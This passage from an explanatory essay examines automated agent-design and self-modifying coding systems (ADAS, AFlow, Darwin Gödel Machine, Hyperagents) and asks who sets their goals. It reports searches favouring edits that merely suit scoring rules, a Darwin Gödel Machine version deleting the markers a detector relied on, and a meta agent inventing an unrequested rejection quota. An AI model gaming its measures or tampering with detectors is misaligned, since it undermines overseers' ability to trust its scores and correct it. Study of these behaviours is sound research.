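People supplied nearly everything except the result, but some of what they supplied was unnecessary. When Hu and colleagues removed the familiar designs from the archive before starting, the search still found agents that beat every hand-designed one. The score in mathematics rose from 53.4 to 67.5 per cent, possibly because the familiar designs had narrowed the range of ideas the search tried. Scores in the other three subjects were slightly lower.

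The starting prompt also asks for "interestingly new" agents and lets the meta agent decide what counts as interesting. In this small way, the meta agent sets a goal. Its choice influences which designs the search tries, but an interesting design that is wrong still gets a low score.

### AFlow's tree of workflows

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024) think in *AFLOW* that the archive is the weak point of ADAS. As it grows, the meta agent's prompt fills up with complete old designs, and the model has to infer why the good ones worked. AFlow instead keeps a tree in which each branch is a single edit, and the meta agent can see what earlier edits to the same workflow achieved.

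AFlow describes a workflow as nodes and edges. Each node is one call to a language model, specified by a model, a prompt, a temperature (how random the output is) and an output format. The edges are code, including loops and conditions, that determines which node runs next and what input it receives. Zhang and colleagues fix the model, temperature and format to keep the search manageable, and let the meta agent change the prompts and the code.

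They also provide operators, which are ready-made combinations of nodes:

- Generate produces an answer, and Format puts it into the required form.
- Review and Revise criticises an answer and then rewrites it. The checking loop at the complaints desk does roughly this.
- Ensemble compares several answers and picks the most consistent one.
- Test runs a piece of code against test cases and has the model fix it if it fails.
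- Programmer writes Python code and executes it, which is useful for arithmetic.
- Custom is a plain model call for which the meta agent writes the prompt.

The whole problem fits on one line:

W* = arg max G(W, T), for W in S

Here T is the task, G is the evaluation function, S is the set of workflows that AFlow can express, and W* is the workflow in S with the highest score. The equation summarizes the instrument view well, because people supply T, G and S and the machine only finds W*. Opponents of that view can reply that W* contains prompts, and that a prompt may determine what the task means. The equation can't settle this disagreement, because it represents W as a single object and leaves out its contents.

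AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from programs that play board games. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow rather than a board position.

Before the search starts, AFlow sets aside a fifth of the questions for validation and runs a blank template on them five times. It keeps the questions on which the scores varied most, because those are the most informative. People wrote that rule, but the variation in a language model's scores determines which questions are used to test later workflows.

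In each round, AFlow first picks an existing workflow to modify. The meta agent reads that workflow, the record of earlier edits to it and a log of its answers, then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt. AFlow runs the new version five times on the validation questions and averages the scores. Finally, it records the edit and whether it helped, so the meta agent can use this information if AFlow picks the same workflow again. The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the three best workflows have not changed for five rounds.

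### Which workflow to modify next

If AFlow always modified the best workflow so far, it could get stuck with a design that was good early on but had no room to improve. If it chose at random, it would waste most of its rounds. The rule for choosing a parent mixes the two:

P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

P(i) is the probability of picking workflow i from n candidates, sᵢ is its score and s_max is the highest score among them. The first term gives every candidate an equal chance, while the second favours high scores, with α controlling how strongly. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. Zhang and colleagues give λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, and they keep the blank starting workflow among the candidates so that the search can always start again.

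Suppose the complaints desk has three candidates. The manager's original version scores 70, a later one scores 80, and the version with the designing program's closing sentence scores 86. The exponential terms are exp(0) = 1 for the best version, exp(0.4 × −6) ≈ 0.0907 for the middle one and exp(0.4 × −16) ≈ 0.0017 for the original, which add up to about 1.0924. The middle version's probability is therefore

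0.2/3 + 0.8 × 0.0907/1.0924 ≈ 0.067 + 0.066 = 0.133

That calculation enters the scores as percentages. They appear as fractions (0.86, 0.80 and 0.70) in the paper's search log, but the paper doesn't specify which form to use, and the choice greatly changes the result.

| Version of the desk | Score | Chance of selection, scores as percentages | Chance of selection, scores as fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
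| With the closing sentence | 86 | 79.9% | 34.1% |
| Later version | 80 | 13.3% | 33.5% |
| Manager's original | 70 | 6.8% | 32.4% |

With fractions, the rule chooses almost at random. With percentages, four out of five new versions would descend from the one that discourages customers from replying, and most would presumably inherit the sentence. An appendix to the paper swaps the two constants, giving λ = 0.4 and α = 0.2, which would change the percentage column to 58.0, 26.8 and 15.2. These settings affect how quickly an unwanted edit spreads through later versions, even though nobody would think of them as part of the shop's goals. Anyone who has to judge such a system should therefore look up the values it actually uses.

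### What the search found

On six benchmarks covering reading, programming and mathematics, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3 per cent. The best hand-designed method averaged 76.0, a direct call to the same model, GPT-4o-mini, averaged 72.8, and the workflows that ADAS found averaged 67.2. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the comparison, had developed AFlow and so had an interest in the result, but it still suggests that a search can return a workflow that performs worse than a plain model call.

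AFlow did almost as well without the operators, scoring 93.1 per cent on GSM8K compared with 93.5 per cent with them. Without them, it also built its own version of Ensemble, in which three prompts solve the problem in different ways and a fourth compares the results.

In the published log of a search on hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 48.7 per cent in the first round to 55.1 in the fifth. During the search, the meta agent made three separate edited versions of one workflow that had scored 52.4 per cent. It described each edit in almost the same way, as generating several solutions and selecting the most consistent, but the new versions scored 52.8, 47.2 and 52.4. Either the code differed in ways that the descriptions leave out, or the scores are noisy. A manager who read only the descriptions would have learned very little about what had changed, which is a problem for anyone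 who hopes to control a system by monitoring its change log.

Some of the successful edits had little to do with mathematics. One added an instruction to put the final answer in a box, using notation from the typesetting language LaTeX. Zhang and colleagues explain that the meta agent picked up this pattern from the scoring feedback without knowing the scoring rules. The same thing happened in a reading benchmark, where the winning workflow ends with a prompt that cuts the answer down to a bare name or phrase. These edits are harmless, and a user might welcome the shorter answers, but they arose in the same way as the desk's closing sentence, because the search favors any edit that raises the score, including one that only suits the way answers are scored.

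### A run that cost 44 dollars

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes another AFlow run in enough detail to follow it from settings to result. The paper introduces EarthAgent, a system that plans the analysis of satellite images, and compares it with several methods, including AFlow. A typical task is a question about flood damage or crop health. The answer is an ordered list of tools, for example one that downloads images, one that removes the effect of the atmosphere and one that finds the flooded area. The benchmark scores the list without running the tools.

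Li and colleagues gave AFlow 248 tasks and kept 996 for testing. They used the recommended settings, with a sample count of 4, at most 20 rounds and 5 validation rounds. The search cost about $44.

The resulting workflow makes six model calls for each question. It drafts a list of tools, refines the draft, and checks that no essential tool is missing. Ensemble then chooses among the three lists, a further call corrects the chosen one, and the last call tidies the format. The correcting prompt requires every plan to download satellite images, then apply two standard corrections, and end by formatting the data or writing a report.

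Those rules are sensible for most tasks, but they aren't always what a user needs. Someone who already has corrected images would get a plan to download and correct them again. Nobody on the team wrote the word "must" into that prompt. The case resembles the refund rule at the complaints desk, except that equal refunds are at least one way of being fair, while an unnecessary download does nothing to answer the user's question.

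The scores are consistent with this. AFlow's plans resembled the reference plans as closely as EarthAgent's did, with a structural score of 0.68 for both. But they contained only 39 per cent of the tools that the benchmark counts as essential, compared with 66 per cent for EarthAgent and 62 per cent for three debating agents. On simple earth science questions, AFlow's figure was 19 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that AFlow produces plausible plans with essential tools missing. A fixed beginning and ending would contribute to this, because they make any plan look right superficially. EarthAgent's designers made the comparison, and their description of the run doesn't specify which of the benchmark's scores the search was maximising, so AFlow may have been set to maximise structural similarity rather than the inclusion of essential tools.

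| Part | Who supplied it in the satellite run |
|---|---|
| Task set | Language models wrote the tasks, using a procedure that Li and colleagues designed |
| Measure | Li and colleagues defined the scores, and a language model decided which tools were essential |
| Building blocks | Zhang and colleagues designed the operators, and Li and colleagues supplied the list of satellite tools |
| Starting prompt | The recommended AFlow setup |
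| Final workflow | The search, including the rules about what every plan must contain |

People contributed less directly to the first two rows than they did for ADAS. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated diagrams of which tools depend on which. GPT-4o-mini generated a scenario for each path through a diagram, then wrote a question whose answer would be that path. Automatic filters and some human checks removed 663 of the 1,907 questions. A language model also identified the essential tools in each reference answer. People designed the procedure and could have changed any of it, so on the origin account the benchmark is still theirs. But they supplied a method for producing the tasks and the measure rather than producing them directly, and a model's output determined much of what counts as a good plan before the search began.

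### Building blocks that the system derives itself

AFlow's operators are the most obvious human contribution left in the workflow itself. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2025) set out to remove them in *A2Flow* because someone has to craft operators for each kind of task. Operators that suit school mathematics are little use to a program that has to find a mug in a simulated kitchen.

A²Flow starts from expert demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task. A language model turns each example into a small program made of task-specific operators, then groups similar operators from different examples and merges them. Finally, it works through six separate lines of reasoning, refining the result three times in each, and combines the six results into a short list of general operators. For ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the list was Planner, Executor and Validator. A²Flow then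 searches for a workflow as AFlow does, except that each operator can use the outputs of all the operators before it, not just the last one.

Zhao and colleagues report that A²Flow averaged 81.5 per cent on the six benchmarks that AFlow used, compared with 79.6 for AFlow. They give AFlow's score on HumanEval, a programming test, as 90.9 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues had reported 94.7. Using Zhang and colleagues' figure reduces the gap between the averages from 1.9 points to 1.2. A²Flow had a larger advantage in simulated household tasks and a crafting game, where it averaged 38.4 per cent and AFlow 32.2.

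A test on the hard mathematics problems suggests that machines do not yet design better building blocks than people do. AFlow's hand-made operators scored 56.2 per cent, while the machine-derived operators scored 53.9 per cent on their own. The machine-derived operators did better, at 58.5 per cent, only when they had access to all the earlier outputs. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the hand-made operators would have performed with the same access.

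People also partly shape the derived operators. The extraction prompt gives "execution, validation, etc." as examples of what to look for, and two of the three operators for household tasks are Executor and Validator. People also chose the demonstrations, which show what experts consider a good way to do the task.

The human-written parts of these systems have been disappearing in a particular order. ADAS could do without its seed designs, AFlow could nearly do without its operators, and A²Flow derives operators from examples. All three still need an evaluation function from outside. This is because a search can generate a missing building block and use the score to test whether it works, but it has no comparable way to test whether the score is the right one. Defenders of human authorship can fairly say that the remaining human-written part matters most. But having a person choose the measure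 guarantees little, as in the complaints desk example, where the manager chose the measure herself.

### Whether the search learns, and whether it pays

Hu and colleagues describe their archive as a set of stepping stones. In the ARC search, varied feedback, expert evaluators and human-like comments appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and the best design combined all three. On this account, the system accumulates knowledge as a research group does, and no person directed the development that led to the final workflow.

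El, Yuksekgonul and Zou tested that idea in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025). They found that a meta agent that sees all its previous designs does worse than one that ignores them. An evolutionary approach, in which new designs descend from selected earlier ones, did better. This supports AFlow's criticism of the ADAS archive and weakens the stepping-stone account for searches that use the full archive. The winning design may well reuse an idea from round 5, but a meta agent with no memory might have produced an equally good design.

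The finding also affects how much of a design can be credited to the search. A search that doesn't learn from its results amounts to asking a language model for 30 designs and keeping the best. The designs then reflect the model's training and the choice among them reflects the measure, so the search itself contributes little. A search that builds on its own results has a better claim to authorship, because its later designs depend on discoveries that were in neither the model nor the instructions.

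El and colleagues also found that the designs from a search tend to behave alike, so using several of them together adds little. On two datasets, they found that designing and running the machine-made agents cost less overall than running hand-designed ones, provided that the agents handled more than about 15,000 examples. On the other datasets, the improvement didn't justify the cost of the search, however many examples there were.

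If a search for a new complaints-desk workflow costs $300 and the workflow saves two cents on each complaint, the shop breaks even after 15,000 complaints, or 50 days at 300 a day. Cheaper models don't necessarily shorten that time, because they reduce the saving on each complaint as well as the cost of the search. The calculation also assumes that the complaints stay the same for 50 days and that the manager's time is free. If she reads every edit, as she should according to the control account, the search costs considerably more.

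### A workflow for each request

Searching for a workflow with a benchmark makes sense for a shop that answers the same kinds of complaint every day, but many people have a single job and no benchmark for it. Zhang and colleagues tried AFlow on such a job, writing a short novel about people who experience time differently depending on their regrets. A novel has no answer key, so GPT-4o scored each attempt out of 20 for relevance, quality, coherence and closeness to the expected standard. Three paid readers also scored the attempts to check whether GPT-4o's scores could be trusted.

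GPT-4o and the readers gave the best attempt similar marks but differed widely on the worst. The blank first workflow got 12 from GPT-4o and 2 from the readers. After eight rounds, AFlow had a workflow that wrote an outline, then character profiles, then the chapters one by one. The resulting novel got 20 from GPT-4o and 19.3 from the readers.

The winning novel was 27,000 words long. Without a workflow, the model had declined the job on the grounds that it couldn't write a story of "exactly 20,000 words", so the request seems to have included a length, which the novel exceeded by about a third. Full marks for relevance required a response that "perfectly addresses all aspects of the prompt". This could be called goal displacement, since an explicit condition was lost between the request and the score. But the human readers hardly minded, and perhaps the person who asked for the novel wouldn't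 have minded either, since the wording of a request doesn't show which of its conditions are serious.

Later systems do not search for a workflow at the moment of use. MAS-GPT, which Ye, Tang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a language model trained to read a user's question and write a complete workflow for it in one pass, as code that other model calls then carry out. Its training data paired questions with workflows that had handled them well. The researchers did the scoring when they chose these pairs, so the system does not use an archive or score candidates while the user waits.

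Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, creates its workflow as it works instead of writing it down in advance. Moonshot trained the model to act as an orchestrator that creates sub-agents as needed, up to about 100 at a time, and gives each one a subtask. Only the orchestrator was trained, while the sub-agents stayed fixed. Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator for good results and, early in training, also for running sub-agents in parallel, because it otherwise tended to do everything one step at a time. The company then gradually withdrew the extra reward. If a small request sets twenty agents to work, the reason may be how the model was trained rather than what the task required.

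With ADAS or AFlow, the manager would have chosen the measure herself, and though she chose badly, she could have replaced it the next morning. With a trained orchestrator, she types her request, but the company that trained the model has already chosen the reward function, and she can't see or edit it.

Yet her own words may serve her better than her count of silent customers did. An orchestrator at least receives the word "fairly", and if she adds that customers with broken heaters should get an answer the same day, it can act on that without a new benchmark. On the control account, she might gain authorship by giving up the measure, provided the system follows her reasons and not just whatever earned a reward in training. A benchmark score would have given her some evidence of that, however poor, but when a workflow is built for a single request and then discarded, she has to judge from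 the result.

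## How AI systems rewrite their own code, and what they cannot edit

ADAS and AFlow rewrite other agents' workflows, but the meta agent that does the rewriting keeps the same prompts and code throughout. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including all three ADAS researchers, removed that separation in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system begins as a single coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code, and produces new versions of itself. It is partly named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin Gödel Machine instead tests each new version on programming tasks.

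The design relies on the fact that a coding agent's scaffold is itself a folder of code, so editing the scaffold is a programming job. An agent that gets better at programming should therefore also get better at improving itself, and one benchmark can measure both skills. This does not apply to the complaints desk, because an answering agent that gets better at calming angry customers does not thereby get better at editing Python.

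### One edit from start to finish

The first agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose trained parameters stay frozen throughout. It has two tools, a command line and a file editor. The editor can only show or overwrite whole files, so the agent has to rewrite an entire file to change one word. The main experiment uses SWE-bench, a set of real problems that people reported in open-source Python projects. The agent has to fix the software, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded.

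Each round starts with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours good agents, and the second favours agents with few children. In an archive of three agents, the rule might give these results:

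| Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

The best agent already has four children, so it is not the most likely to be chosen as a parent. AFlow's rule does not adjust for the number of children. With this adjustment, the version of the desk that discourages replies would lose its lead after a few rounds, although its children would probably still contain the unwanted sentence.

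Next, in outline, the parent diagnoses its own failures by reading the logs and proposing a feature that would have helped. In the experiments, a different model, OpenAI's o1, did this by following a prompt that the researchers wrote. The prompt contains the agent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted fix, and the hidden tests with their results. o1 had to propose one improvement that would help on any software project, worded as a feature request that an engineer could carry out. The prompt also includes practical advice, such as a ban on infinite loops.

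The parent then carries out the request on its own code. In one case, it replaced the overwrite command with one that swaps a single passage of text for another. The new command makes no change if the passage is missing or appears more than once. The agent also wrote five tests for the tool. The result was agent 24 in the SWE-bench run, and many later improvements built on it.

Agents are scored in stages because testing one on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. Every new agent tries 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code try another 50. An agent that solves more than 40 per cent of the 60 and is one of the two best in the archive tries another 140.

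Finally, the new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however low its score. Only 51.3 per cent of the self-edits produced an agent that met this condition. Weak agents stay in the archive because they sometimes have strong descendants. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents.

### What self-editing added

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Besides the better editing tool, the system added ways to view part of a file, to make several attempts at a task, and to have another model call pick the best attempt. A human engineer might have made the same changes, which all affect how the agent fixes software but not the criteria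 for a successful fix.

Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system, to find out which parts were responsible.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

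The version in which the first agent makes every edit is roughly ADAS applied to coding agents. It gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. Letting improved agents do the editing therefore accounts for about 11 points of the full system's gain, whereas removing the archive reduced the gain by 27. Building new agents from a varied archive of old versions seems to have mattered more than self-modification, which fits El and colleagues' finding that evolutionary searches do better than a meta agent that reads every past design.

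Even the 11 points are uncertain, because the comparison held the number of rounds constant but not the spending, and it seems to rest on single runs. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the version without self-modification and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each.

The diagnosis prompt is another reason for caution, since o1 could see the hidden tests and might have suggested changes that help only on those tests. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and found no sign of this. They also ran the finished agents on other models. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent. The Polyglot agent, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini doing the exercises, beat the first agent by only about one point on two Claude models. So some of the self-edits were general improvements,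 while others mostly suited one model.

Current scores are much higher than these. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised an agent's score from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, and from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The Polyglot scaffold solved 96.9 per cent of the whole benchmark when run on a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Besides basing edits on single failures, the system compares an agent's attempts at different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. The agents have no access to the hidden tests while they evolve.

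Before it had edited itself, the agent scored 68.3 per cent, which was already better than the Darwin Gödel Machine did after two weeks of editing. This seems to be mainly because the agent ran on a newer model. Much of the progress in coding agents since 2025 has come from better models, and none of these systems changes the model it runs on.

### Breeding in groups

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of agents as the unit that changes. A fixed rule picks two parents from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and solve different tasks from their nearest rivals. The system pools the parents' records, including their past edits and a failed attempt from each. Each parent then rewrites its own code using the whole pool, so a useful tool can pass from one line of descent to another.

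With the same number of agents, this method scored 71.0 per cent on SWE-bench and 88.3 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 56.7 and 68.3 per cent for a method modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its best agent drew on 17 earlier agents, while the other method's best agent drew on 9. Applying the origin account to such an agent would mean tracing its code through 17 sources instead of one line of ancestors.

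Each agent in the group takes the benchmark alone and gets its own score, and the members share only experience. Despite the name, the group isn't a collective with a joint task. The method shows that agents can shape one another's code, but it leaves open who would set the goal if they had to work on one task together.

### Making the editor editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself, but the prompt that tells o1 how to diagnose failures stays the same from round 1 to round 80. People wrote that prompt specifically for coding. Jenny Zhang's next project started from this limitation. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier system relies on coding skill and self-improvement skill being the same. An agent that got better at writing poems would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Adding another agent to improve the editor wouldn't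 solve the problem, because that agent would itself be fixed.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. Both start out very simple. The task agent makes one model call and returns the answer. The meta agent gets a one-line instruction, "Modify any part of the codebase", along with the locations of the code and earlier test results, and the number of rounds remaining. The archive and parent selection work much as before.

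Zhang and colleagues ran this system for 100 rounds on two jobs at once, and repeated the experiment five times. In the paper-review job, the task agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. The median score on papers not used in the search rose from 0.0 to 0.710. Part of that gain came from learning to answer "accept" or "reject", because the first agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. One later version accepted 99 per cent of the papers and was right 49 per cent of the time, so an agent that had learned only the format would score about 0.5. A reviewer designed by hand, which scored 0.630, is a more informative comparison than the first agent.

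The other job was to design rewards for a four-legged robot in a simulator. The score on a new task rose from 0.060 to 0.372. In a separate experiment, the hyperagent improved from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full Polyglot benchmark of programming exercises. It did so without a diagnosis prompt designed for coding, and improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had.

The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored a median of 0.0 on both new jobs. After the researchers rewrote its diagnosis prompt for these jobs, it scored 0.590 in paper review and 0.348 in robot rewards. The hyperagent's medians are higher, but the differences are not statistically significant. Its clearest achievement is that nobody had to rewrite the prompt. The diagnosis prompt is therefore another human-written building block, like those in the previous section, that can be replaced.

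### A test of who made the improvement

In a further experiment to isolate the meta agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards and gave them an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They transferred the whole program, only one of its parts, or neither (which meant starting from the original program). The meta agent then had 50 rounds to improve the task agent, but could not improve itself.

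| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.00 to 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00 to 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.54 to 0.63 |

The meta agent accounted for nearly all of the gain. It had never seen mathematics grading, so it must have brought something general with it. Although no researcher had asked for it, the evolved meta agents had written code in earlier rounds to record each version's scores, store conclusions for later versions, and warn when a reviewer gave almost the same answer to every paper.

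The gain may be less sophisticated than it looks. The first grading agent also scored zero because of its format, and the original meta agent usually failed to fix even that in 50 attempts. A meta agent that reads the test results before editing anything would have a large advantage. Transfer gives at least a good head start, but the advantage shrank in longer runs where every part could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance.

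Still, the experiment is relevant to authorship because it shows a search building on its own results. All four conditions used the same model, tasks and measure, and differed only in code that earlier versions of the system had written. That code made the later designs possible, so the system has a stronger claim than ADAS to be the author of its designs. Whether it is also the author of their goal depends on what it could edit.

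### The parts that stay fixed

The published accounts of both systems draw this boundary explicitly, and the later paper has an appendix on it.

| Part | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and workflow for doing the task | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes the next change | Fixed, with a human-written prompt | Editable |
| Tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
| Measure | Fixed | Fixed |
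| Parent selection | Fixed | Fixed, except in one preliminary experiment |
| Number of rounds | Fixed | Fixed |
| Model weights (the trained parameters) | Fixed | Fixed |

The two systems differ only in the second row. Zhang and colleagues say they made the other parts uneditable for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine also leave the tasks, measure, selection rule and model unchanged.

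Hyperagents provide about the strongest evidence available that humans set the goals of self-modifying systems. The people who run a hyperagent choose its tasks and the measure of success, and the program can't change either. Zhang and colleagues say that the system "does not alter the underlying task definitions" and optimises for the objectives it receives. On the origin account, the goal comes from the researchers. On the function account, the surviving edits are for raising scores on the researchers' measure, because they were selected by that measure. The researchers can also stop a run or replace the benchmark, which partly satisfies the control account.

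Limiting what an agent can edit protects the measure of its performance better than the purpose of that measure. Hiding the final test tasks prevents an agent from copying the answers, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still exploit weaknesses in the training tasks. An agent can also tamper with the data a fixed measure uses. In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one version deleted the markers that a detector relied on.

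Some of the fixed parts also set goals through decisions that look purely technical. A hyperagent that works on two jobs is scored on the average of its two results, so one more correct prediction per hundred papers counts as much as a 0.01 improvement in the robot's score. It is unlikely that anyone values the two equally. The researchers gave the system no other priorities, and it decided how to divide its effort between the jobs.

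The editable part also contains text about goals. The original instruction to modify "any part of the codebase" doesn't mention improvement or paper review. A later version of the meta agent wrote a longer prompt to replace it, which describes an agent "tasked with improving the agent system" and tells it to look for weaknesses in the test results. But the outer loop had favoured better scores since the first round, so the new prompt only stated a goal that was already shaping the system. The next two cases are harder to settle because they add something the researchers had not supplied.

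### Rewards for a robot

A robot in this kind of experiment learns by trial and error. A short program called a reward function scores each movement, and the robot gradually learns to move in ways that earn higher scores. Whoever writes the reward function sets the robot's goal. In the hyperagent experiments, people described the task in words, such as walking forward at a certain speed, and the task agent wrote the reward function.

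A system that can't edit its own measure was therefore writing the measure for another learner. The reward function is the robot's entire goal, but the researchers use it as a tool and judge it by a separate score. For walking, that score depends on how far the robot's speed differs from the requested speed.

The hyperagent's prompt for this job grew to include many details missing from the request. It recommends rewarding the robot for keeping its body about 0.32 metres above the ground, and penalising tilting, sideways drift and jerky movements. Some of these ideas may have come from the default reward function that the task agent also received. In form, the additions satisfy Richardson's conditions for specifying an end. They describe how the robot should walk, and every robot that walks forward smoothly and upright at the right speed also walks forward at the right speed.

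However, specifying how to do something can also be a means to an end. Robots that thrash tend to fall over, so a penalty for jerky movement may simply help them reach the right speed. An engineer could find out by removing the penalty and training the robot again. If its speed became less accurate, the penalty was a means to the researchers' end. If its speed stayed the same but it now lurched, the penalty was part of the definition of walking, and the system had specified part of the end. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test, and the result might well differ from one penalty to another.

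The test task is easier to classify, because the hyperagent found a clever means to the goal it was given. The robot had to get its torso as high as possible. The obvious reward function rewards height directly, and a robot trained that way stands as tall as it can and stays there, scoring 0.348. The hyperagent's reward functions almost always produced a robot that jumps, with a median score of 0.372. Jumping requires the robot to crouch first, so a good reward function has to briefly encourage the opposite of what the request says.

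"As high as possible" can mean standing tall or jumping, and someone who wanted a camera held steadily above a crowd would be annoyed to get a jumping robot. The researchers' score, not the hyperagent, determined which meaning applied, because jumping scored higher. In this case, people set the goal when they wrote the measure, whether or not they had jumping in mind.

### A target for the next version

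The other case comes from the notes that hyperagents keep for later versions. In one run, version 66 had come to accept 94 per cent of the papers it reviewed, which was far too many. The meta agent rewrote the review prompt and recorded its target for the new one: "62-64% accuracy with 55-65% reject rate."

The accuracy half of the target is only a milestone towards the researchers' goal, because accuracy is their own measure. The rejection rate, however, is not part of that measure. A reviewer that rejects 75 per cent of papers scores the same as one that rejects 40 per cent if both make the same number of mistakes.

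The notes show roughly where the range of 55 to 65 per cent came from. Version 55 was 63 per cent accurate and rejected three papers in four, which was "too harsh" according to the notes. Version 64 was 61 per cent accurate, rejected a little under half, and received praise in the notes for its balance. The meta agent decided to combine the two, and the range lies between their rejection rates.

It was the wrong range to aim for in the long run. Version 55 accepted 38 per cent of the papers that the conferences had accepted and 12 per cent of those they had rejected, for an overall acceptance rate of 25 per cent. If p is the share of papers that the conferences accepted, then

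0.38p + 0.12(1 − p) = 0.25, so p = 0.5

A perfect reviewer would therefore reject exactly half of this sample, but a reviewer that kept to the target would have to reject at least 5 good papers in every 100, however well it understood them. The meta agent had the figures to work this out, but it seems to have relied on its two best attempts instead.

A reviewer can reject 60 per cent of the papers and still pick the wrong ones, so the rejection target fails Richardson's test and is only a mediocre means. It could still lead to goal displacement, because it was stored in a lasting memory that later versions consult. The fixed measure offers some protection against this. Once reviewers became accurate enough for the target to hold them back, a version that ignored the target would score higher and be more likely to become a parent.

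The word "harsh" is harder to explain. Version 55 was the best reviewer on the list by the researchers' measure, yet the meta agent treated its severity as a defect and looked for a more balanced version. It may have expected balanced reviewers to improve further, in which case balance was a means to that end. Or it may have absorbed the idea that a good reviewer gives authors a fair chance from its language model's training text about peer review. In that case, it was applying a small part of a definition of good reviewing that nobody had asked it to supply.

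The system's choices when balance and accuracy conflict are better evidence of whether balance was a goal in itself than the wording of a note. The most accurate reviewer from these experiments is prompted to "err on the side of rejection" when in doubt. The system seems to have given up balance for a higher score, which suggests that balance was only a means. The comparison is imperfect, since that reviewer may come from a different run.

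A quota like this would be more troubling at the complaints desk. Suppose the answering agent revises its instructions to say that the next version should refuse between 55 and 65 per cent of refund requests. In the paper-review experiment, a bad quota eventually lowers the score, because the measure compares every decision with what a conference actually decided. At the complaints desk, the quota might even raise the score on the manager's measure, since many people who are refused a refund give up. A quota that started as a guess about how to raise the score could therefore stay in the instructions for years, and customers would experience it as the shop's policy.

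## Checking whether the system still pursues what was asked

Human organisations also acquire policies that nobody decided on. The sociologist Robert Merton described officials who follow rules so faithfully that obeying them becomes the point of the job. A clerk who once asked for a form to help people faster ends up refusing to help anyone who lacks it. This is called goal displacement, and in Merton's words, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". The dictionary entry *goals-displacement* credits Robert Michels with first noticing it, in the German Social Democratic Party, and adds that the new goals often serve the interests of employees.

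An organisation's own statements are a poor guide to whether it still pursues the goals it was given. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), Charles Perrow looked for a hospital's goals in its operating policies. He described official goals, stated in the charter and annual report, as "purposely vague and general". Operative goals are those the organisation pursues through its daily decisions. A hospital's charter may list patient care, teaching and research, while its budget favours one of them year after year.

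A measure can produce an operative goal that nobody would put in a charter. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers wrote angry letters, but overpaid customers often kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The complaints desk also treats silence as success, but its customers fall silent when they give up, so a similar measure pushes the desk towards paying too little. Either result would be hard to predict from the measure alone.

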